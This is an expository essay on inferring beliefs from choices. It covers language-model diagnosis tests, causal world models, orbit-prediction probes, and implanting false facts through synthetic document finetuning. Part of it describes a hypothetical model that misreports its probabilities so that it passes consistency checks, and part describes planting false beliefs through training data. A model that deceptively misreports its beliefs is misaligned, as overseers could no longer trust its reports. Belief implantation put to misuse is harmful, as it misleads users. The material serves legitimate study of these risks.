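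The unawareness itself is harder to observe. Before the discovery, she values the two tickets "$1 if it rains" and "$1 if it stays dry" at a dollar in total, just like someone who has thought of tornadoes and considers them impossible. The observer can't tell these two people apart by offering a bet on a tornado, because the offer would make her aware of tornadoes.

People may also suspect that their lists are incomplete. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and infer from their choices how likely they think such a discovery is. If the forecaster assigned a 5% probability to weather she hadn't thought of, she would value the two tickets at 95 cents in total. That total alone wouldn't prove that she doubts her list, since Bob's prices for heads and tails also added up to less than a dollar, and he was only averse to ambiguity.

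### Should the old odds survive?

The main objection to reverse Bayesianism is that a discovery can be a good reason to change the old odds. The forecaster who is evenly split between a 90% law and a 10% law for rain might learn, without having seen a tornado, that one day in ten brings a tornado instead of the usual weather wherever the 90% law holds, and that tornadoes never occur under the other law. She can then keep the two laws equally likely or preserve the odds between the old states, but not both.

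| | Before | Laws kept even | Old odds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% law, rain | 45% | 40.5% | 42.6% |
| 90% law, no rain | 5% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 90% law, tornado | not listed | 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% law, rain | 5% | 5% | 4.7% |
| 10% law, no rain | 45% | 45% | 42.6% |
| Total for the 90% law | 50% | 50% | 52.6% |

Reverse Bayesianism requires the last column, where she becomes more confident of the 90% law merely because she has heard that tornadoes come with it. It seems more natural to keep her confidence in each law the same and let the odds between the old states change.

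Defenders of the rule can reply that the law in the middle column isn't the one she started with, since the old law gave tornadoes no probability. On this view, her experience of wet and dry days survives the discovery, and the rule preserves it. Karni and Vierø similarly argue that an old model can still guide a person after a discovery has proved it wrong. But the reply leaves open how she should carry her confidence in an old law over to its successor, which is the main question for someone who reasons from laws to weather.

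Another reply is that becoming aware of a possibility is different from getting information about it, so reverse Bayesianism would apply to the first step and Bayes' rule to the second. If the forecaster discovers tornadoes by seeing one, she first adds them to her list, keeping the old odds, and then updates on what she saw. The update can make the 90% law almost certain without breaking either rule. But it also eliminates every state in which today's weather was of a kind she already knew. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't constrain the odds between the new states that remain, so it gives her no guidance on what to expect tomorrow.

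Experiments suggest that people's reactions depend on the kind of change they face. In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When a change of regime was possible, participants eventually replaced their model of the old world with a completely different one. An earlier version, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2020), reports two pre-registered experiments in which participants departed less from reverse Bayesianism than from ordinary Bayesian updating, and didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee it.

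Finding no systematic departure is weaker evidence than finding a close match, since people can err in both directions and still be right on average. When the regime may have changed, people's behaviour looks more like Ortoleva's rule, in which a person drops one prior and adopts another. So to predict how someone will react to a discovery, an observer would need to know whether that person thinks the old world has gained something or been replaced by a different one. The observer can't learn this from the person's bets on rain before the discovery.

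## Medical diagnosis by language models and what choices say about belief

Offering someone a bet on a tornado makes her aware of tornadoes, which changes the belief the bet was meant to measure. This problem is easier to avoid with a language model, because an experimenter can ask one question, then ask another in a new conversation where the model has no record of the first, and repeat both as often as needed. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* to test whether the probabilities that language models state for an illness explain the diagnoses they choose.

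### Stating a probability and choosing a diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues took cases from four medical settings. The heart disease cases came from hospital records of heart tracings, and the diabetes cases came from a US health survey. The cases of fever and of crying in children came from probability models that a paediatrics expert had built. They sampled 200 cases in each setting and ran each one five times. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one with high and one with minimal *reasoning*, the text a system writes to work through a problem before it answers.

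In one conversation, the system received a short description, such as a man of 50 to 69 in hospital with a particular abnormality in his heart tracing, and gave the probability that he had heart disease. In a separate conversation, given the same description, it answered whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The possible actions are to diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer.

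To infer a probability from these actions, an observer would have to know how much worse the system considers a missed illness than a false alarm. Experimenters who study people often assume that they want money and pay them for accurate answers. Yamin and colleagues thought that any such assumption about a language model would be hard to justify. So they started from the stated probability and checked whether it covers everything about the patient's condition that the decisions reveal. Let *p* be the stated probability, *a* the action, and θ the true condition, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The test is whether

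P(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = P(θ = 1 | *p*) for every action *a*.

Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. Suppose a system states a 30% probability of an illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have it, and diagnoses it in 40 of the 100.

| | Ill, out of the 40 it diagnoses | Ill, out of the other 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The stated 30% covers everything the decisions reveal | 12 | 18 |
| The decisions reveal more | 20 | 10 |

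In the first row, 30% of each group is ill, so the decisions add no information. In the second row, half of the diagnosed patients are ill but only a sixth of the others are. The system must have used information about these patients that its stated probability leaves out.

The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate. If 45 of the 100 patients were ill, the system would still pass as long as 45% of each group were ill.

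The test works for any agent that is roughly rational, whatever it wants. Formally, the agent chooses a probability *q*(*a*) for each action so as to maximise

Σ *q*(*a*) · EU(*a*) − *C*(*q*),

where EU(*a*) is the action's expected utility and *C* is a convex cost. Depending on *C*, this describes an agent that makes random mistakes, or one that pays a price for departing from a default policy. The agent's utility may depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but on nothing else in the description. Without that restriction, a system could care about the patient's age or sex for its own sake, and some such preference would explain any set of diagnoses.

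A system that stated random numbers and made random diagnoses would pass the first test, so Yamin and colleagues added a second. As the stated probability rises, the system's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill.

All four systems failed the first test in all four settings. To see how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The more the decision improves the prediction, the more the stated probability had left out. In the made-up case above, knowing the decision would cut the average squared error by about 13%. These are the percentage cuts for the real systems (the averages imply the figure for Llama on diabetes):

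| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

The cut was clearly above zero in 8 of the 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair for fever and diabetes, but on heart disease even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out a lot. On the second test, nine combinations passed clearly, six showed no clear violation, and one (Llama on fever) failed.

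### What passing or failing shows

A system can fail the first test without withholding any information. Suppose it assigns some patients a probability of 20% and others 40%, but tends to round both to 30% when asked. Its decisions will separate the two groups better than its stated probabilities do, even though both come from the same beliefs.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for this by treating the belief as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 and each answer as a noisy measurement of it. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf. Three questions were about probability and 13 required a decision.

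Some of the decisions were bets. A system that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not should accept when it puts the chance of illness above 1/3, just like someone who stands to win $10 or lose $5 on rain. Smolin and Wilder also presented the same trade-off as a probability threshold and as the relative cost of misses and false alarms. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

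log-odds of "yes" = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · log-odds of *z*,

with β*ⱼ* above zero, so that a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. They then inferred *z* from some of a system's answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable systems, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. In the best systems, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker systems were less consistent, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. The strongest systems, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this inconsistency.

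A system can pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests without reporting its beliefs correctly. Yamin and colleagues show that if a system passes, some roughly rational agent who sincerely held the stated probabilities would behave the same way. But an agent with different beliefs could also behave that way. Suppose a system diagnoses an illness whenever it puts the chance above 50%, but always states half the probability it acts on. Halving keeps different probabilities distinct and in the same order, so the system passes whenever a truthful one would. An observer who trusted the stated probabilities would see it diagnose whenever they exceed 25%, and would conclude that it treats a missed illness as three times as bad as a false alarm, when it actually treats them as equally bad.

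The clerk and the cyclist posed the same problem, because a different belief combined with a different taste produced the same choices. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting. Bets with stated payoffs, like those of Smolin and Wilder, would expose the halving, provided the system cares only about the points in the prompt.

### Whether the beliefs follow Bayes' rule

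A system's stated probabilities may explain its decisions and still contradict one another. If a system states the chance of heart disease for each age group, and the chance that the patient is in each group, the weighted average should equal the chance of heart disease it states when it isn't given the patient's age. Yamin and colleagues found that language models usually deviated from this rule much more than a statistical model fitted to the true probabilities. Systems that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

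Telling the systems to use Bayesian reasoning didn't reliably reduce their typical error, measured against the true probabilities. The error rose from 0.23 to 0.28 for GPT-5 with high reasoning but fell from 0.34 to 0.28 for Llama.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues, in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, treat a language model as a rule that turns a belief and some evidence into a new belief. Their measure, the *information processing gap*, is how far the new belief departs from the one Bayes' rule requires. For example, suppose a system says that 20% of certain patients are ill, and that a symptom occurs in 60% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. After it learns that a patient has the symptom, Bayes' rule gives

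0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 1/3.

If the system says 50% instead, there is a gap.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways for language models to take in evidence. Some produced almost exactly Bayesian updates, while others followed a learned heuristic, which often led to better performance on later tasks. Chen and colleagues infer from this that the systems' probabilistic models of the world are misspecified. In the example, if half the patients with the symptom really are ill, the system's answer of 50% is right. At least one of the three numbers it started from must then be wrong, because Bayes' rule would have given 50% if all three were correct.

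This comes closer to a meta-level belief than the diagnosis tests do, because the 60% and the 30% describe how illness produces symptoms. But the observer built this world model from the system's answers. The heuristic may do better because it uses knowledge missing from those answers, just as the diagnoses contained information that the stated probabilities didn't.

Other tests have also found departures from Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) used the game of Twenty Questions and an artificial setting called ProteinWorld, whose simple version has an exact answer. Language models that didn't write out their reasoning failed to update accurately in either setting, across model families and release years. Their answers in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that probabilities must add up to one, though the stronger models were mostly coherent within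 a single conversation.

A test based on coin tosses is directly relevant to second-order beliefs. A Bayesian who is about to see new evidence can't expect it to move her belief in a particular direction. The forecaster who is evenly split between a 90% law and a 10% law puts the chance of rain at 0.50. She will raise it to 0.82 after a wet day and lower it to 0.18 after a dry one, and since she considers both equally likely, the average is still 0.50. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found that language models violate it in simulated series of yes-or-no outcomes.

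Anyone who bets as if a coin had a fixed, unknown bias must satisfy this property. If a system violates it, no second-order belief about a fixed bias fits its predictions, so an observer cannot use de Finetti's theorem to recover one.

### The dispute over the word "belief"

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica Hullman, 2026) is a comic dialogue in which a speaker tries to present a study of medical decisions by language models. The audience interrupts as soon as the speaker says "beliefs". The speaker offers "subjective distributions" instead, and someone objects that "subjective" implies experience. "Risk representations" and "pseudo-probability vectors" also draw objections, and time runs out before the audience hears much about the results.

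In the comments, Hullman said she wasn't recommending casual use of the word "belief". Her speaker faces a dilemma because decision theorists normally call the probability distribution they elicit from an agent its beliefs, and she has never seen anyone object when the agent is an idealised one in a theory. One reader objected that the word makes it easier to think of a language model as a person, and that the clumsier technical terms do less harm. Another replied by comparing the case to a well-known 1987 study by the economist John Rust, who used Harold Zurcher's decisions about replacing bus engines to infer what model Zurcher was using.

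Wilder, a co-author of both decision studies above, defends the word "belief" in a newsletter post. He thinks it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system if knowing them helps predict what the system will do elsewhere. In his view, the beliefs must also explain its behaviour as more or less rational, because a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He adds that some standard of rationality is unavoidable, since sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could account for any behaviour.

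Smolin and Wilder report that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe an *interpretationist* view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. An interpretationist who accepted Smolin and Wilder's results would conclude that the strongest systems have beliefs, at least about questions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder don't insist on this, and say a sceptic could accept all their results but deny that they are evidence of belief. David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" may suit such a sceptic, because it refers to the pattern of behaviour and leaves open whether the system has beliefs in the full sense.

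Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask more of a belief. They propose four criteria for deciding whether something inside a language model represents its beliefs:

- accuracy: it should track the truth reasonably well.
- coherence: the beliefs should be consistent with one another.
- uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- use: the system should act on it.

Yamin and colleagues present their tests as a way to apply the last criterion, which the strongest systems come close to meeting. The evidence on coherence is much weaker. On uniformity, Smolin and Wilder fitted their equations in two settings and successfully predicted the best systems' decisions in the third. But Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria apply to internal states, and all these tests measure only outputs.

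Even a model's outputs can point to two different beliefs. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' answers with the probabilities they gave to possible next words. A model could pick the right odds in a multiple-choice question and still give the outcomes different odds when it continued a text about them. The paper tested models from 2024, but the problem for an observer is more general, because "belief" could refer to either set of odds.

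The best argument against attributing beliefs to language models applies even when a belief is defined as whatever helps predict behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses that definition and finds it harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. The models' beliefs are less stable and depend far more on context, and the models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that puts a patient's risk at 30% may therefore be estimating the risk, or playing a doctor who would say 30%.

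Consistent answers don't settle whether the beliefs belong to the system or to a doctor it is playing, because an actor who plays a doctor well is consistent too. Smolin and Wilder varied the decision and its wording, but they didn't design their 16 questions to put the system into different roles. An interpretationist can reply that the doctor's beliefs still predict what the system does in that conversation. That may be enough to predict what the system will say next about this patient, but it isn't enough to predict how the system will behave in another role.

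### Whose belief it is

Wilder asks whether the belief belongs to the trained network, to the network with a particular system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), or to the network with a whole conversation history. The belief could also belong to a *persona*, a character the network can adopt. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a network first learns a distribution over personas from its training text, and later training selects and refines one, the Assistant, which has its own goals, beliefs and values. If so, the network would resemble Ortoleva's forecaster, who has a list of priors but uses one at a time.

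Smolin and Wilder measured how much a network's beliefs vary between conversations. They took 30 cases in each setting and had the network write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. After each piece, they asked five times for a probability. In the two networks they tested, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A network's answers after one piece of reasoning usually helped predict its decisions after another, but not as well as answers given after the same piece did.

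Neither the network nor the conversation is therefore always the right thing to assign beliefs to. Training gives conversations with the same network similar beliefs, but reasoning makes those beliefs diverge. This complicates the diagnosis study, which took the probability from one conversation and the decision from another. If the system's reasoning leads it to a probability of 20% in the first conversation and 40% in the second, the decision can carry information about the patient that the stated probability doesn't, even if each conversation is internally consistent.

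### Equal probabilities, different causes

Wilder describes the tasks in the diagnosis study as simple, with a single unknown state and a finite menu of actions. These tasks test first-order beliefs, so a system could state its probabilities sincerely and act on them perfectly, and an observer might still not know what it believes about how illness and symptoms arise.

Suppose half the patients at a clinic are depressed. Of those, 90% sleep badly, compared with 10% of the others. Two AI systems know these figures. One has a world model in which depression causes bad sleep, and the other has one in which bad sleep causes depression. Both put the chance of depression at 90% for a patient who sleeps badly and 10% for one who sleeps well. If they have the same goals, they make the same diagnoses, and no test on ordinary patients can distinguish them.

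Now the clinic gives everyone a sleeping pill that always works. The first system no longer treats good sleep as evidence about depression, so it puts every patient's chance of depression at 50%. The second system treats poor sleep as a cause of depression that the pill has removed, so it puts the chance at 10%. To predict their diagnoses, an observer has to know what each system believes about cause and effect.

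### The uncertain medical AI

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict without knowing this. It represents an agent's world model as a *structural causal model*, which has a rule for each variable that determines its value from other variables and unobserved factors. An *intervention*, such as giving everyone a sleeping pill, replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged. A belief is any probability that follows from the model. These are as-if beliefs, because Bellot and colleagues make no claim about how the system works inside.

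They assume that the system chooses whatever its model says has the highest expected utility. They also assume it is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the system. A grounded system has no false first-order beliefs about that environment.

In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Patients are of five equally common types, which nobody can observe:

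| Type | Blood pressure | Result of A | Result of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | ill | well |
| 2 | poor | ill | well |
| 3 | poor | well | ill |
| 4 | good | well | well |
| 5 | poor | ill | ill |

Treatment B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the system prefers B. Then doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was good already. But there are no data on how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond to either treatment with good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit all the data and fill in the gap differently:

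| World model | Well with A | Well with B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| With good blood pressure, types 3 and 5 respond to B, and none of the three responds to A | 20% | 80% | B |
| With good blood pressure, all three respond to A and none to B | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can't tell which of these models the system has, and so can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The data do limit what the system can believe. Type 4 will get well with A whatever happens to the three uncertain types, so the success rate of A must lie between 20% and 80%. Types 1 and 4 will get well with B, so its rate must lie between 40% and 100%. The advantage of B over A is therefore somewhere between −40 and +80 percentage points. In general, the smallest advantage of B that fits the data is

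P(good blood pressure and well, with B) + P(good blood pressure and ill, with A) − 1,

using the probabilities from before the change. Here that is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4. If the result is above zero, the observer can be sure that the system won't choose A. If neither this formula nor the matching one for A gives a number above zero, both choices remain possible.

Suppose instead that 90% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with. With B, 80% of all patients have good blood pressure and get well, and with A, 30% have good blood pressure and stay ill. The formula gives 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1, so B is better by at least 10 points in every world model that fits. Past behaviour is a better guide when the new drug changes little for most patients.

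Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. In the original example, the smallest possible advantage is −0.4 for B and −0.8 for A. If the system's predictions may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, these limits fall to −0.55 for B and −0.88 for A. The system may also have learned to pursue a different version of health from the one the observer measures. If at least 90% of the patients who are well by the observer's measure are also well by the system's, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two versions are related, both limits are −1, so past behaviour doesn't help to narrow them.

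Past behaviour is equally useless if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how. The observer can do better by watching the system in several environments or by knowing something about the causal structure.

Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even when the environment stays the same. For example, an observer may want to know whether the system believes a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, which is one definition of fairness. Bellot and colleagues prove that whatever the system does, its behaviour is compatible with a world model in which belonging to the other group would have made no difference.

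### What robust choices reveal

Two of the same researchers, Richens and Everitt, had earlier proved a result that seems to suggest the opposite. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they consider an agent that keeps making the best choice after its environment changes. They show that an observer who knows what the agent would choose after every change of a certain kind can work out the causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the observer gets an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. They conclude that any agent this robust must have learned a causal model.

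These changes set or shift one variable without regard to the others, or are random mixtures of such changes. The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent switches from one decision to another, much as an observer finds a bettor's probability of rain by raising the possible loss until the bettor is indifferent.

Suppose the two systems at the clinic both diagnose depression when they put its chance above 1/3, and that everyone has taken the sleeping pill. The first system diagnoses depression and the second doesn't, so the observer already knows that they have different causal models. Then the experimenter announces that a random share *r* of patients has also had a treatment that always cures depression. The first system now puts the chance of depression at 0.5 × (1 − *r*), and it stops diagnosing depression when *r* reaches 1/3. The observer can work out from that switch that the system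 put the chance at (1/3)/(2/3), or 50%, before the announcement.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision must not change anything else that affects the agent's utility. Diagnosis qualifies, because calling patients depressed doesn't make them so, but treatment changes their health and falls outside the theorem.
- The observer must know the agent's utility function.
- The best decision must depend on the environment. If one diagnosis were always best, the agent would never switch.
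- The agent must choose well after every mixture of changes, not only the few that an experimenter might try.
- The list of variables must include every common cause of two or more of the others.

The theorem also holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence. Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables and a yes-or-no decision, and measured how its errors grew as the agent's choices got worse.

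The two results are consistent because the observers know different things. The observer in Bellot and colleagues' example has seen the system only before the second drug arrives. Richens and Everitt's observer already knows what the agent chooses after every change, so it doesn't need to predict those choices. The causal model would still help predict what the agent would choose if it had a different goal.

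Richens and Everitt's agent also has to do well in the real world, so the observer recovers the true model. The seller who considered only shallow demand lines did not meet this requirement. But the mathematics would also apply to an agent that made the best choices according to a false model, as long as it did so after every change and met the other conditions. The observer would then recover the false model.

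An experimenter could try a small version of this with a language model by adding the sleeping pill to the patient's description and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. The experimenter would have to make sure that the system treated the pill as a fact about the patient and not as a cue to play a different doctor. The choice of variables could also mislead the experimenter. Grief, for example, can cause both depression and bad sleep. If the system's world model includes grief but the experimenter's list doesn't, the system's answers may fit neither of the two causal models the experimenter is comparing.

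## Orbits and implanted facts as tests of belief in a law

An experimenter studying a finished AI system has to guess which variables its world model contains. If she instead trains a network on data generated by a law she knows, she can check whether the network has learned that law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) did this with planetary orbits.

### Predicting an orbit without its law

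In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted where a planet would be but didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity. The force between a planet and the sun is

F = G · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant.

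For a single planet orbiting its sun undisturbed, Kepler's rules and Newton's law predict the same positions, so someone who predicts those positions perfectly might believe in either. The predictions differ when something changes. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and its sun suddenly loses half its mass. By Newton's law, the planet is now moving just fast enough to escape and never come back. Someone who only knows how to continue an ellipse would expect it to keep circling. The sleeping pill separated the two diagnostic systems for the same reason.

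Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned each one into a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. In solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. When predicting one step ahead, it had an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

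### The inductive-bias probe

Many rules fit a handful of examples, so anything that learns from a few examples must favour some rules over others. Its *inductive bias* is the set of rules it tends to pick. For a Bayesian, the starting weights on world models do this job. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's law would carry it over to new tasks, and they built a test of this called an *inductive-bias probe*:

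1. Choose the world model to test. For orbits, it says that everything depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which physicists call the system's state.
2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks of 100 examples each, and every answer was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each task.
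4. Have all the copies give answers for the same set of new orbits.
5. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar answers across the copies, and orbits in different states get different ones. For comparison, do the same with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state directly.

The probe tests which orbits the network treats as alike. It doesn't mark any single answer as right or wrong, because 100 examples leave room for several reasonable answers. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

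Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated this with about 10,000 simulated solar systems and used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predictions. They ran the search on five samples, which they called galaxies:

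| Sample | Formula for the force | Does distance matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² | yes |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) | yes |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) | no |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) | no |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | yes |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) | no |

The same search applied to the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

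The table shows that the network had no single, simple law of force. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that it extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample, but the differences may come from noise. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task), and if those predictions are mostly noise, a search through sines and cosines will find a different strange formula each time.

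A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network couldn't have learned the masses from positions. Because the force depends on those masses, the test could be considered unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two true force values from every orbit in the test, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search again returned a wrong formula, *m*₁/exp(*r*).

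In a smaller experiment, they gave three commercial language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' estimates for the other moments were mostly poor. All three can recite Newton's law, so a system that can state a law won't necessarily use it on an unlabelled problem. But this test covered only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025.

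### A line and a board game

Vafa and colleagues tried the probe on two simpler worlds. In one, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take it from position 1 to position 2, so a network that keeps track of the position should treat these sequences alike in any new task. The other world was the board game Othello, where different orders of play can lead to the same board. Here are the scores of five kinds of network, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing:

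| | Line: same position treated alike | Line: different positions told apart | Othello: same board treated alike | Othello: different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All five had learned to predict legal moves, every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

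The Othello networks were more likely to confuse two different boards when both allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling such boards apart, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. In Savage's terms, the networks behaved as if they had a small world that leaves out distinctions their training never required.

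A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something about the board. Learning to predict moves lowered the transformer's score from 0.84 to 0.62 for telling boards apart, but raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% on a new task, judging which player had more pieces.

### Whether the network had the law after all

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the failure on how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at first the network had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. Without accurate positions, it couldn't compute the distances needed to calculate the force.

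They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and tested how well a simple linear formula could read physical quantities from its internal activity. These are the R² values:

| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
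| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would. With two, an easy method is Newton's:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so this method needs the force.

The networks given more past positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing networks by accuracy would therefore favor those that represent Newton's force less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

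But their problem was easier than the original. Every sun in their data had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on where the planet was. They also looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what a network does with a new task.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes a different objection, that fine-tuning a network to predict forces destroys the physics it had already learned. The paper repeats the solar-system test with and without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the predicted forces had almost no correlation with the true ones for the inner planets, and a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter, as if the sun were pushing it away. Forces read from the unaltered network had correlations above 0.85 on the same planets, though this method had trouble with Venus and Uranus.

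Vafa and colleagues had already given a reason to distrust such readings. Several descriptions of the world may be readable from a network's activity, and reading them doesn't show which one the network uses. Their results also count against the objection, at least for Othello, because longer fine-tuning made little difference. The transformer's scores were 0.78 and 0.59 after 10 rounds of fine-tuning, and 0.71 and 0.63 after 500. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a later review, still cites the orbit experiment as a case of accurate prediction without the underlying physics.

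An experimenter could learn more by changing the network's internal value for the force and seeing whether the predicted path bends by the right amount. If it did, the network would be using the force to predict orbits. But it might not use the force for anything else, which matters to anyone trying to predict how the network will handle a new problem.

### Putting a claim into a language model

Researchers can also train a system to accept a claim and then test how far the claim affects what it does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used *synthetic document finetuning*. To implant the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they wrote a description of a world where this is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000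 ordinary web pages and trained another language model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text.

They compared this with two other methods. One was to put the claim in the prompt, and the other was to edit the parts of the network that store a fact. They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the system use the claim when nobody mentions it? For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment.
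- **Robustness.** Does the claim survive a challenge? They told the system that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage, and had another language model argue with it for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** Does the system represent the claim as it represents true statements? They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims.

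Editing the network did badly throughout. Prompting affected a wide range of answers, but the system often dropped the claim under pressure. Document training usually did well on all three measures. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, and systems changed position partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Larger models held the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, and GPT-4.1 was among the firmest, so greater capability had not made these systems better at rejecting what they were trained on. Slocum and colleagues warn that this could change if developers later train systems to question their own beliefs.

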